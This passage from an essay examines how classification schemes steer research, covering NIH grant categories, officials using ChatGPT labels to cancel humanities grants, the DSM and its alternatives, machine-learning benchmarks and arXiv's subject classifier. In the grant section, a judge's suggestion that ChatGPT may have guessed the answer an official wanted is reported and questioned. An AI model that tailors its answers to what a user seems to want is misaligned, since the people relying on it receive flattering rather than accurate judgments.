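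Supporters of targeting can cite the same data, because only 13% of the publications shared no category with their grant. Most research stayed at least partly on its grant's subject and also touched on something else.

Publications from grants awarded through requests for applications, which fund narrowly defined subjects, were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, or about three after a fuller adjustment for the type of grant. This is the most surprising result, because one would expect such grants to produce fewer results outside their subject. Aslan and colleagues call their results "descriptive, not causal". Requests for applications may attract different researchers or concern subjects that naturally overlap with others, and a category counted as unexpected may not have surprised the scientist.

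These findings make it less likely that a funding category confines the research done under it. They are weaker evidence about entrenchment, because the classifier could only reassign publications from one official category to another. It could not flag work on a problem with no NIH category as unexpected. The study also left out grants that had no category.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

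In 2025 US officials used a language model's labels in deciding which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. The Endowment is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, gives the fullest account.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end support for "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI. The endowment's staff went through the grants made under President Biden and rated each one low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched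 the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and put the results on lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

To find more grants to cancel, Fox turned to those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

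ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also answered yes for a plan to digitize old medical books with movable paper flaps, because the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed what answer Fox wanted. That is possible, but the wording of the prompt could explain much of the result. It asked whether a project related "at all" to diversity, and almost any project about people does in some way. A careful human given the same question and the same two or three sentences might also have said yes to many of the projects.

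Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a final spreadsheet. The lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that the reasons in the spreadsheet came from ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare the projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

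This is much more direct evidence than anything from NIH. Officials used ChatGPT to classify research, put its answers in a spreadsheet and used the spreadsheet to take away money. It is still hard to say how many grants were cancelled because of the labels. Fox and Cavanaugh cancelled about 97% of the grants across the two groups, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". If nearly everything was going to be cancelled anyway, the labels may have served as justifications more often than they changed decisions. However, McMahon lists ChatGPT's output among the things DOGE used to select grants, along with keyword searches and whether the grants dated from the Biden administration.

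On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. A more accurate classifier would probably not have changed the outcome, because these grounds concern who made the decision and what they were trying to penalize. The ruling permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August.

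The DEI label did a lot of damage without being entrenched. It was certainly contingent, and it probably changed some decisions, but Fox could easily have dropped it the next day because no one had built a course, a database or a series of annual figures around it. NIH's categories are entrenched. Dropping one would break a series that goes back to 2008 and annoy whoever asked for it. However, there is little evidence that the table itself has caused anyone to lose a grant.

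A lasting taxonomy has one protection that Fox's label lacked. NIH publishes the projects in each category, so a researcher can see a mistake and complain. The scholars who lost their grants received a letter about the agency's priorities, and only learned how the selection had worked after they sued. Even a temporary label could have lasting effects if applicants learned to avoid the words that triggered it.

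### The lists that alignment funders publish

Funders of alignment research publish lists of subjects before anyone applies, so their categories are more like NIH's requests for applications than its annual table.

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In its 2025 request for proposals, with about $40 million available, it listed 21 research areas in five groups and marked the ones it most wanted to support. The groups included attacks on models, sophisticated misbehaviour by language models, and model transparency. The imaginary paper about a probe for deceptive models would fit "activation monitoring", in the transparency group. A researcher could also present the deliberately deceptive model as a stress test for alignment methods, which would put it in the group on attacks. The list also included less predictable work,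 with one area for "moonshots" and another for clearer thinking about the risks.

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched with other organizations in 2025, divides the subject largely by academic discipline. Its areas include computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, as well as interpretability. This suits a fund that wants to attract people from outside the field, because an economist can find a familiar term more easily in this list than in one that isn't organized by discipline.

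Both arrangements are defensible, so the headings meet the first condition of the test for entrenchment. But because the arrangements differ, either one is easier to escape, since a researcher who doesn't fit one list may fit the other. That would change if the main funders adopted the same list.

There seems to be no published evidence that applicants choose different problems because of these lists. Given the sums involved, some probably do, but the effect could be small. A list steers research only if someone drops one problem and takes up another, and a rise in proposals on activation monitoring after a funder names it would not by itself show this. The proposals could come from people who were already doing that work and now had somewhere to send it, or from people who gave an existing project a new title.

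Fellowships have a similar difficulty. MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, matches its fellows with mentors, who usually propose or shape the projects. If many fellows work on interpretability, that may reflect which mentors were available and whom they accepted. A count of finished projects by topic can't separate these influences from applicants' own interests, or show that a heading on an application form made a difference.

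There is better evidence that funders' lists shape maps of the field than that the maps shape funding. Toner and Acharya drew on an Open Philanthropy list, and Silva and Oduro drew on agendas such as Anthropic's. A later funder who uses such a map to look for gaps relies partly on an earlier funder's or company's opinion of what the field contains.

Funders could find out whether their lists of research areas change what people work on, because they have the rejected applications as well as the successful ones, and many researchers apply more than once. If a funder added one area and removed another, it could compare what the same people proposed before and after, and ask them what they would have proposed without the list. If it kept part of its budget for proposals on any subject, it could do the same for applicants who had never seen the list.

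## How categories become research questions: psychiatric diagnoses and machine-learning benchmarks

Categories can shape research even when they don't affect who gets a grant, because researchers use them to decide whom or what to study. A team investigating schizophrenia has to choose which patients to recruit, and a team improving a question-answering program has to choose which questions to test it on. If every team makes these choices using the same categories, the results will be organized by those categories, and researchers may never collect the evidence that would support different ones. Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether this happened in their field.

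### How psychiatrists came to agree on diagnoses

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, lists and defines mental disorders for clinicians, researchers, insurers and courts. The American Psychiatric Association published the first edition in 1952. The early editions described disorders loosely, and psychiatrists often disagreed about the same patient. In *You Aren't In The DSM*, Aftab cites a 1949 study in which three clinicians agreed on a specific diagnosis only 20% of the time. In a 1971 study, American and British psychiatrists watched videotaped interviews with eight patients. For some patients, most of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, while most of the British diagnosed manic-depressive illness, a personality disorder or a neurotic illness.

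The third edition, DSM-III, replaced the loose descriptions with checklists in 1980. The 1968 edition had described "anxiety neurosis" as anxious over-concern that could extend to panic. A diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder, the nearest equivalent in the current manual, requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, with at least three of six listed symptoms. The worry must also cause significant distress or interfere with the person's life.

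Besides disagreement between doctors, financial pressure contributed to the change. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (Kawa and Giordano, 2012) describes how insurers and the federal government were cutting support for psychiatry in the 1970s, partly because its diagnoses seemed so inconsistent. Psychologists and social workers also offered similar talking therapies for less money. Precise criteria made psychiatry look more like the rest of medicine.

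The new edition also divided disorders more finely. "Phobic neurosis" became five phobic disorders, for example, and "depressive neurosis" became four categories of major depression. The total number of disorders depends on what the person counting treats as separate. Kawa and Giordano count 265 in DSM-III, up from 182 in the previous edition, but Aftab cites a later count of 228 for the same book.

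DSM-III's task force put reliability first, meaning that different clinicians should give the same patient the same diagnosis. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funds psychiatric research, paid for two years of field trials to test this. A reliable diagnosis can still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't pick out a distinct condition. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the task force knew validity was important but lacked the evidence to establish it, and hoped it would follow once diagnoses were reliable.

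Two doctors using the same checklist may agree that two patients have major depression without learning whether the patients have the same illness. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, chose five because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA’s Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026). The criteria allow 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people can both qualify with only one symptom in common.

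### When the diagnoses became a requirement

Steven Hyman, a psychiatrist who directed NIMH from 1996 to 2001, has made the best-known argument that the DSM held research back. In *Psychiatric diagnosis*, he writes that many funders and journal editors around the world required researchers to use definitions from the DSM or its international counterpart, the ICD, because they believed this would make studies comparable. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* is more cautious about how formal the requirement was. It describes NIMH-funded studies as "often" framed in terms of DSM diagnoses, and allows that the requirement may sometimes have been a tacit habit of thought.

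NIH's disease categories, described in the previous section, sort grants that NIH has already awarded. A DSM diagnosis usually enters a study before it begins:

1. A researcher who wants to study the causes of schizophrenia recruits people who meet the criteria, and healthy people for comparison.
2. People with some of the symptoms but not enough for the diagnosis belong in neither group, so the researcher turns them away.
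3. Any difference between the two groups becomes a finding about schizophrenia.
4. Later applicants cite the finding as a reason to study schizophrenia further.

A wrongly drawn boundary could survive this process for a long time, because the people who would reveal the mistake, those with partial or mixed symptoms, are missing from the data. The growing literature also encourages reification, because a diagnosis with thousands of papers about it looks more like a natural fact than one a committee has just proposed.

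Hyman's earlier article, *The diagnosis of mental disorders* (2010), calls the result "epistemic blinders". The later essay argues that, because the manual was dominant, little research was done that could have led to more than adjustments to the existing diagnoses.

### The evidence that the boundaries were wrong

Hyman points out that people with one DSM diagnosis very often qualify for others. If 10% of people had an anxiety disorder, 10% had depression, and the two were unrelated, about 1% would have both. The real overlap between DSM disorders is far greater than chance would produce, and the disorders that most often occur together also share genetic and other risk factors. Hyman thinks the simplest explanation is that the manual divides single illnesses into several diagnoses.

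Some of the overlap could have other causes. One illness can lead to another, as when heavy drinking leads to depression. The checklists for generalized anxiety disorder and major depression both include tiredness, poor concentration and bad sleep. The 1987 revision also allowed clinicians to give several diagnoses at once, which would have raised the recorded overlap even if patients had not changed. The shared symptoms still support part of the argument, because they show that how a committee writes its checklists can create a pattern that researchers later have to explain.

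Residual diagnoses are another sign of trouble. Psychiatrists understand schizophrenia as a chronic illness, but "chronic" was too vague for a checklist, so the manual requires at least six months of illness. People with similar symptoms who had been ill for less time then needed a separate diagnosis, schizophreniform disorder. Many patients with psychosis fit neither diagnosis and received one "not otherwise specified". Under DSM-IV, the 1994 edition, clinicians used the residual diagnosis for eating disorders more often than anorexia or bulimia.

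A residual category larger than the named ones is hard to defend as a classification of patients, but it doesn't prove that a disorder is missing from the list. In a short commentary in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012), the sociologist Owen Whooley suggests that clinicians use vague diagnoses partly to keep their freedom of judgment. A doctor may write "not otherwise specified" because the patient is unusual, or because a more exact label wouldn't change the treatment.

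The genetic evidence is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how clinicians fill in forms. By 2015, international research groups had examined common genetic variants in nearly 50,000 people with schizophrenia and found hundreds of places in the genome that each contributed a little to the risk. Hyman reports that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share about 70% of the common variants involved, and schizophrenia and autism about 20%. Families also often include people with different diagnoses, as one would expect if relatives inherit different mixtures of the same risks.

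Two distinct illnesses can share a risk factor, as lung cancer and heart disease share smoking. But the people who designed DSM-III expected symptoms, family history, the course of an illness and laboratory tests to converge on the same set of disorders, and after more than 30 years this evidence had not converged.

This evidence also complicates the claim that the diagnoses limited what researchers could discover. The genetic studies compared people grouped by standard diagnoses and still found that the diagnoses overlapped. A common definition probably made it easier to pool tens of thousands of patients from many countries. The DSM therefore did not prevent researchers from finding evidence against it, although it may have delayed them. It is impossible to say how much sooner they would have found it with looser categories, because the small studies of the 1980s could not have detected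 such weak genetic effects under any classification.

### What common criteria made possible

The main defence of the DSM is that researchers need to know whom other researchers have studied. If a drug helped "depressed" patients in Boston but not in London before 1980, psychiatrists in the two cities might have meant different things by depression. With a shared checklist, a reader can at least rule out that explanation. In Columbia Medicine's *Columbia and the DSM*, the psychiatrist Michael First says that "all the studies" of the past 40 years have used the DSM to organize knowledge about mental disorders. "All" is an exaggeration, but the large body of research that uses the DSM's categories is a good reason to keep them, and it would also make them hard to replace with a better set.

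Hyman denies that the criteria made studies comparable in the way funders hoped. People with the same diagnosis often respond differently to treatment, which suggests the label covers several conditions. He also says the manual never achieved its main aim, high rates of agreement between clinicians.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of study. A treatment trial tests whether a treatment helps people whom a doctor can recognize, and a checklist describes those people even if their illnesses have different causes. A search for causes works badly in such a mixed group, because an effect that is strong in a tenth of the patients looks weak in the average. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist who also contributed to the discussion in Phillips and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. He thinks research on causes has to work outside the DSM, while treatment trials should continue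 to use it, and that the manual should change only after researchers discover causes. The introduction to the same discussion accepts that uniform criteria can confine researchers to the questions the criteria suggest.

### The Research Domain Criteria

In 2009 NIMH started the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for studying mental illness that starts from ordinary functions of the mind and brain rather than from DSM diagnoses. These functions include attention, learning from reward and responding to threat. RDoC groups them into six broad domains (originally five) and encourages researchers to measure each function in several ways, including behaviour, questionnaires and brain activity.

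*Symptom modelling can be influenced by psychiatric categories* (Fellowes, 2017) quotes a study proposal from the framework's developers. The study would recruit everyone who came to an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnosis. Researchers would show the patients frightening images while scanning the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. They would then divide the patients into strong and weak responders, without using their diagnoses, and compare the severity and duration of their problems.

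Fellowes also gives a hypothetical example of what this might uncover, presented here with numbers added to show the arithmetic. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 people with depression and 1,000 with borderline personality disorder, and find the same biological mechanism in 50 from each group. Everyone with the mechanism has poor social skills, and nobody else does.

| How researchers group the 2,000 people | People in the group | People with the mechanism |
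|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Borderline personality disorder | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Poor social skills | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| No such difficulty | 1,900 | 0 |

A study of either diagnosis would report a minor factor that affects one patient in 20. Grouping the same people by symptom would show that the factor and the symptom match perfectly. Real results are never this tidy, but the example shows how a category can hide a cause even from researchers who measure everything correctly.

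NIMH moved away from the DSM less abruptly than Hyman suggests when he describes the institute as having dropped it as a basis for grant applications. Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, most of them NIMH staff, write in *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (2022) that the institute "never stopped funding research focused on existing diagnostic categories". It published 17 funding opportunities specifically for RDoC research, and the resulting grants led to more than 1,000 papers. RDoC projects also competed for ordinary grants.

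They acknowledge that researchers may have adopted the framework to improve their chances of winning funding, but are reassured that European funders have supported similar work. This shows that other funders found the idea attractive, but European researchers can choose a framework to win funding just as American ones can.

RDoC also introduced its own categories. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues) cites recent findings that RDoC's divisions are too broad or not specific enough for the brain circuits they are meant to describe. If NIMH had required every applicant to use the new domains, it might have replaced one set of premature boundaries with another.

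### Twenty years of NIMH grants

The best available measure of how far NIMH's research moved away from single diagnoses comes from a language model. In *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to score the titles and abstracts of 8,897 grants that NIMH first funded between 2003 and 2023, worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. The model scored how much each project addressed each of the six RDoC domains, and whether its aims brought together several diagnoses.

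About 20% of the grants crossed diagnoses in this way, and their share rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year. If the rise was steady and NIMH awarded about the same number of grants each year, the share would have risen from roughly 9% in 2003 to 31% in 2023. The share of funding followed a similar trend.

One would expect this if researchers were slowly leaving a set of categories that many of them still found useful. Even at the end of the period, 69% of grants did not bring several diagnoses together. Some of these would have been basic brain research that involved no diagnosis, so not all of them relied on the DSM.

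Perlis concludes that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC "has had the intended impact", but the data don't establish this. The average covers six years before RDoC existed, so it can't show whether the rise began or accelerated in 2009. The genetic findings about overlapping disorders appeared during the same period and could have changed researchers' minds without NIMH's encouragement. Applicants could also have learned to describe familiar projects in more fashionable terms, and a model given only abstracts would count the new wording as a change in research.

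Only funded applications are public, so the study can't distinguish a change in what researchers proposed from a change in what reviewers liked. It also left out several specialized types of grant that NIMH may use for targeted calls. NIMH promoted RDoC partly through such calls, so RDoC's influence could have been larger than the study measured. Comparing funded and rejected applications from before and after 2009 would provide much better evidence.

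The model's labels seem good enough to show a trend. Perlis rated 150 abstracts without seeing those labels, and Cohen's kappa for whether a project crossed diagnoses was 0.66. If Perlis and the model each put a fifth of the abstracts in that class, their labels would match on about 134 of the 150, and Perlis would have rejected about eight of the 30 that the model labeled transdiagnostic. Such errors would mostly make a trend harder to see if they stayed constant for 20 years. They could exaggerate it if recent abstracts use the word "transdiagnostic" more often and are easier for the model to recognize.

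The question put to the model, whether a project combined several diagnoses, also relied on the old categories. A study that recruited people who slept badly, and never mentioned a diagnosis, might have received a lower score than one comparing depression with anxiety, even though it would have relied less on the DSM.

### Deriving categories from symptoms

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, is another alternative to the DSM. A group of psychologists developed it by looking for statistical patterns in people's symptoms. It arranges closely related symptoms into narrow groups and combines these into broader ones, with wide spectra near the top. For instance, "distress" and "fear" are separate parts of a spectrum of "internalizing" problems. People get a score on each dimension instead of either having a disorder or not.

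The method behind such systems is factor analysis. It assumes that answers to many questions reflect a smaller number of underlying factors that nobody can observe directly. In the simplest case, with one factor, a person's standardized answer to question *j* is

*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*f* + *e*ⱼ

Here *f* is the person's level on the factor, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the question reflects it, and *e*ⱼ is everything else that affects the answer. If the factor is the only thing two questions have in common, the correlation between them is *λ*ⱼ × *λ*ₖ. For example, if a question about worry has a strength of 0.8 and one about poor sleep has a strength of 0.7, their correlation would be 0.56. The analysis works backwards from hundreds of such correlations to the factors that could have produced them.

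Factor analysis can only use the questions that somebody asked. If a questionnaire has ten questions about worry and none about shame, the analysis may find a worry factor but can't find a shame factor. Answers to ten versions of nearly the same question will also correlate strongly, and can produce a factor that mainly reflects the questionnaire's wording.

Older categories can carry over into a new taxonomy through the data used to build it. Clinicians and researchers wrote many existing questionnaires to measure DSM disorders, and much of the early evidence for HiTOP's broad spectra came from studies of which DSM diagnoses occurred together. Some diagnostic interviews also ask about the remaining symptoms of depression only if a person reports low mood or loss of interest. This makes the symptoms seem to occur together more reliably than they do, because people who report neither are not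 asked about the others.

Fellowes describes a less obvious route, in which the diagnosis a clinician has in mind can affect which symptoms they identify. Psychiatrists normally assume that they identify symptoms first and then group them into diagnoses. But a symptom is a tendency that someone infers from many pieces of behaviour, so two people may behave in the same way and end up with different symptoms on their records. Researchers using factor analysis would then treat those records as raw facts. Fellowes wrote mainly about RDoC, and gives one detailed example and two short ones to show that this can happen, but does not claim that it is common.

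HiTOP does more than reproduce the DSM. It groups generalized anxiety disorder with depression under distress, and phobias under fear, whereas the DSM classes both generalized anxiety and phobias as anxiety disorders. Statistical analysis can therefore rearrange or merge old categories and show that some boundaries are weak. It is less able to find a problem that no questionnaire covers, just as programs that cluster alignment papers are less able to find a problem that no paper covers.

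| Classification | What it starts from | What it would record about an anxious patient |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | Checklists that committees agreed on | One or more diagnoses, such as generalized anxiety disorder |
| RDoC | Basic functions of the mind and brain | Measurements of, for example, the response to threat |
| HiTOP | Statistical patterns in symptoms | Scores for distress, fear and other dimensions |

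### The manual after DSM-5

Neither alternative has replaced the DSM in clinics, but its publisher, the American Psychiatric Association, now accepts much of the criticism. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026) announced five papers on how the manual might change. The proposed structure would keep diagnoses, but clinicians would also consider the patient's circumstances, biological measurements, and symptoms that occur across many disorders.

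The new manual would also let clinicians choose how specific to be. At a first appointment, it may be clear that someone has a mood disorder but not whether it is depression or bipolar disorder. The clinician could record the broad category and refine it later. Maria Oquendo, who chairs the planning committee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A Penn psychiatrist is helping shape the field's guide*, 2026) that insurers' data already show clinicians using more general diagnoses. The broad categories would give official standing to cases that earlier editions treated as leftovers. Psychiatry at the Margins accepts that these categories could use the existing "unspecified" codes, but warns that putting "unspecified" in their names could leave them with the same low status as before.

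The association also wants to rename the DSM the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. The January announcement only suggested this, but by May Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) reported that the manual "will be renamed", and in August Oquendo said the committee was planning to do it. The next edition has no publication date. Oquendo calls the DSM "at best" a dictionary, and says a change with a big effect on insurance coverage or criminal responsibility would need an extremely strong justification.

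*The DSM needs more than revision*, an editorial on the roadmap, argues that the proposals could add complexity to the same fragile design. That worry seems fair, because the proposed system keeps its diagnoses and adds three other kinds of information. The diagnoses would be hard to drop, though. They began as a way to make doctors agree, but insurers and courts now rely on them, and researchers would lose much of their connection to earlier studies without them.

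### How a leaderboard turns a category into a goal

Machine-learning researchers have benchmarks but no equivalent of the DSM. A benchmark combines a task, such as identifying objects in photographs, with a dataset and a way of scoring results. A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores, so a named research area with a benchmark becomes a competition between teams.

The best-known competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, required programs to sort images into 1,000 categories, about 120 of which were dog breeds. A program that got better at telling terriers apart would therefore move up a leaderboard for recognizing images in general. Distinguishing dog breeds could become a research goal without anyone deciding that it was an important scientific problem, because it counted toward the score.

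Shared benchmarks solve the same problem as shared diagnoses. Before a field has them, each team can choose examples that favor its own method. Once a benchmark exists, reviewers can ask how a new method compares with the best earlier one, and researchers soon learn to include that comparison without being asked. But a method that solves a problem no benchmark covers has no earlier score to beat, so its developers have to persuade readers that the problem matters as well as show that the method works.

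Koch, Denton and colleagues, in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), studied how machine-learning communities used datasets between 2015 and 2020. They took their data from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to software and listed datasets and leaderboards by task. To measure concentration they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *n* datasets with *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on as their numbers of uses, and an average of *x̄* uses, it is

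*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The result is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 when one dataset gets nearly all the use. Suppose a community has four datasets and publishes 100 papers, each using one of them. If the datasets appear in 40, 30, 20 and 10 papers, *G* is 0.25. If one appears in 97 papers and the others in one each, *G* is 0.72.

Koch and colleagues found that most communities were concentrating on fewer datasets over time, and that researchers often borrowed datasets built for other tasks. The communities kept creating new datasets but used established ones more. By June 2021, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the uses Papers with Code had recorded. Language-processing research was a partial exception, with more new datasets and less concentration.

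These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the general-purpose chatbots that developers test on many benchmarks at once. They also don't show that concentration was harmful. A community might settle on one dataset because it is the best, and comparisons would be harder if every team used its own. The borrowing is more worrying, since a dataset designed for one purpose can come to define success at another simply because it is available and has earlier scores.

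The study's measure of concentration also depended on someone else's categories. Koch and colleagues treated the tasks on Papers with Code as research communities, so a different list of tasks would have given them different communities and different Gini coefficients. They had good reason to use the site, since no other source covered so many tasks and datasets.

Meta, which had owned Papers with Code since 2019, closed the site in July 2025, and its address began redirecting to the software-hosting service GitHub. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened a page of trending papers as a replacement, but it ranked papers by recent popularity and did not reproduce the old leaderboards for each task. Copies of the old site's data remained available to download.

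The closure suggests that the list of tasks was less entrenched than the datasets on it. Researchers could keep working on object recognition or translation because the papers, the data and the habit of comparing scores did not depend on the list. They lost a convenient place to look up the best result, and anyone repeating the 2021 study lost a source that was still being updated. A private owner removed thousands of categories from public use at once, which no committee revising the DSM could do.

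### From diagnoses and benchmarks to alignment

No alignment map has the authority that the DSM had in psychiatry. Researchers don't need a heading from TRecursive or the *Shallow review* to get a grant or publish a paper, and no insurer or court relies on those headings. Hyman's strongest complaint was about a requirement, so it doesn't apply to a list people can ignore. The funders' lists in the previous section are closer to requirements, but they differ from one another and some leave room for unexpected proposals.

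Benchmarks are a more likely route to the same result. Suppose an organization publishes a deception test made up of 500 conversations in which a model may state something it has reason to believe is false. The imaginary team with the probe for deceptive models could report a score on it. A team studying models that mislead people by leaving things out could not, although many people would call that deception too. If reviewers began to expect a score, "deception" would gradually come to mean false statements, though no one had argued for that definition. A map with a leaderboard under each heading would make this easier than a map that only lists papers.

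A large residual category is much the same warning sign in alignment taxonomies as in psychiatry, but overlap between categories means something different. When a patient qualifies for two diagnoses, a psychiatrist has reason to ask whether they are really one illness. When a paper belongs under both interpretability and deception, it may simply use a method, interpretability, to study a threat, deception. Overlap would be more suspicious between two threats, for example if nearly every paper on "scheming" also belonged under "deceptive alignment".

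Alignment researchers can also recover from a bad category more easily than psychiatric researchers in one respect. Papers remain available after sorting, so a program can sort them again under new headings in an afternoon, whereas psychiatric researchers can't go back and interview the people a schizophrenia study turned away in 1985. Tests of AI models fall between these cases. Researchers can rescore a model's answers under a broader definition of deception if the laboratory has kept the model and its full answers, but not if it has withdrawn the model and kept only the score.

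## How categories decide what gets seen: arXiv and OpenAlex

Even after publication, a paper may depend on a category to reach its readers. Few researchers look through every new paper. Most follow the daily list for their subject, search within a field, or judge a paper by how its citations compare with those of similar work. In each case, a person or program has already decided what the paper is about.

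arXiv and OpenAlex make such decisions on a very large scale. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and much alignment research first appears there. OpenAlex is a free index of about 322 million articles, books, datasets and other works, with their authors, citations and subjects.

### How arXiv's software sorted physics papers

arXiv grew out of an email list for 150 to 180 physicists that began in 1989. By 2015 it was receiving about 100,000 papers a year and had fewer than six full-time staff. Software made this possible, as Reyes-Galindo explains in *Automating the Horae* (2016), a sociological study that draws on interviews with arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, five of its physics moderators and several authors who had trouble posting there.

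A submission went through these steps:

1. Software looked for technical problems, such as duplicate files.
2. A subject classifier compared the paper's technical words with those of papers in each category.
3. A style filter compared how often the author used very common words, such as "the" and "of".
4. A volunteer moderator looked at any paper the software had flagged, along with the classifier's scores. The moderator could leave it in the category the author had chosen, move it or reject it.

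A paper that nobody flagged appeared automatically. Moderators rejected just under 1% of physics submissions in the year to June 2015. They moved papers more often, and one told Reyes-Galindo that this happened "rather frequently".

The subject classifier was a naive Bayes filter, a simple and old kind of program. In its textbook form, the score of category *c* for a paper with technical words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on is

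score(*c*) = P(*c*) × P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*) × …

Here P(*c*) is the share of all papers in the category, and P(*w* | *c*) is how often the word occurs among the technical words in that category. The filter is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others.

Suppose there are only two categories, superconductivity and gravity, and they are equally large. "Superconductor" makes up one in 100 technical terms in the first and one in 10,000 in the second, and "black hole" has the opposite frequencies. Since the categories are the same size, only the terms affect the comparison.

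| Technical terms in the paper | Score for superconductivity | Score for gravity |
|---|---|---|
| "Superconductor" twice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| "Superconductor" once, "black hole" once | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The paper in the first row clearly belongs under superconductivity. The one in the second row fits neither category better than the other, and a real program might flag it. Its author could be an amateur who has mixed two subjects without understanding either, or one of the physicists who use the mathematics of black holes to study superconductors. Once a category contains enough of these physicists' papers, terms from both subjects count as evidence for that category, but the first few papers don't have this advantage.

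### From sorting papers to judging them

Ginsparg built the classifier to save moderators' time by suggesting where a paper belonged, and moderators who had served for years said their workload had visibly fallen. But occasionally a paper matched no category, and these were often what Ginsparg called "fringe stuff". Ginsparg was surprised that a program made to find a paper's subject seemed to be "detecting *quality*".

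Ginsparg's explanation was that physicists learn to write like other physicists. They pick up the technical terms of their specialty and use ordinary words about as often as their colleagues do, so someone who learned physics on their own stands out in both filters. One moderator went further, saying that if nobody knows where to put a paper, "maybe it's because there is really nothing there to put".

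This probably works as a rule of thumb, because most good physics comes from people in a specialist community. But the classifier measures only whether a paper resembles earlier papers, so it can't distinguish an author who doesn't know the field's language from one who knows it and has a reason to write differently.

Moderators could send a paper that interested no specialist community to a general physics category (mathematics had a similar one). Ginsparg had created it for authors with proper credentials whose papers didn't fit any existing group. The website didn't indicate that it was a lesser category, but physicists knew it was one. One online comment said it was "supposed to be for papers that no serious physicist would read", and another called it a "trash bin".

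General physics on arXiv was therefore a residual category with a bad reputation. A reader who saw the category could conclude that someone had already judged the paper worthless. A paper under "Other interpretability" in the *Shallow review* may be hard to find, but nobody thinks worse of its author for being there.

### arXiv's reasons and the authors' objections

arXiv's main reason for filtering was that it had to protect its volunteers' time. It also existed to serve particular research communities, most with between 1,000 and 2,000 core members, who wanted a list of papers relevant to their work. Without filters, the best-known categories would have filled with papers that their readers had to skip. Moderators had instructions to accept a paper when in doubt, and moving it to general physics at least kept it public. Ginsparg accepted that the move looked "kind of odd" but said it was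 "not a devastating black mark".

Some authors disagreed, including Brian Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize in physics and later took up unorthodox subjects. He accused arXiv of blacklisting people. Ginsparg denied that it targeted individuals, but confirmed that the system immediately flagged papers on topics "past their sell-by date".

Reyes-Galindo's most detailed account is of a physicist, given the pseudonym Sisyphus, who had applied an unusual kind of mathematics to physics for about 35 years. Sisyphus had held temporary jobs at about a dozen highly ranked universities but never a permanent one. Sisyphus had posted papers in arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics without difficulty until arXiv rejected one. According to Sisyphus, the referee saw no point in posting more papers of a sort the author had been writing for decades. arXiv offered to accept the paper if a mainstream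 journal published it. A version eventually appeared in conference proceedings, and arXiv then posted it under general physics.

Another researcher got a paper into the same high-energy category only after a journal had accepted it. In such cases, arXiv applied a stricter standard than a journal did, even though it is meant for sharing work before peer review.

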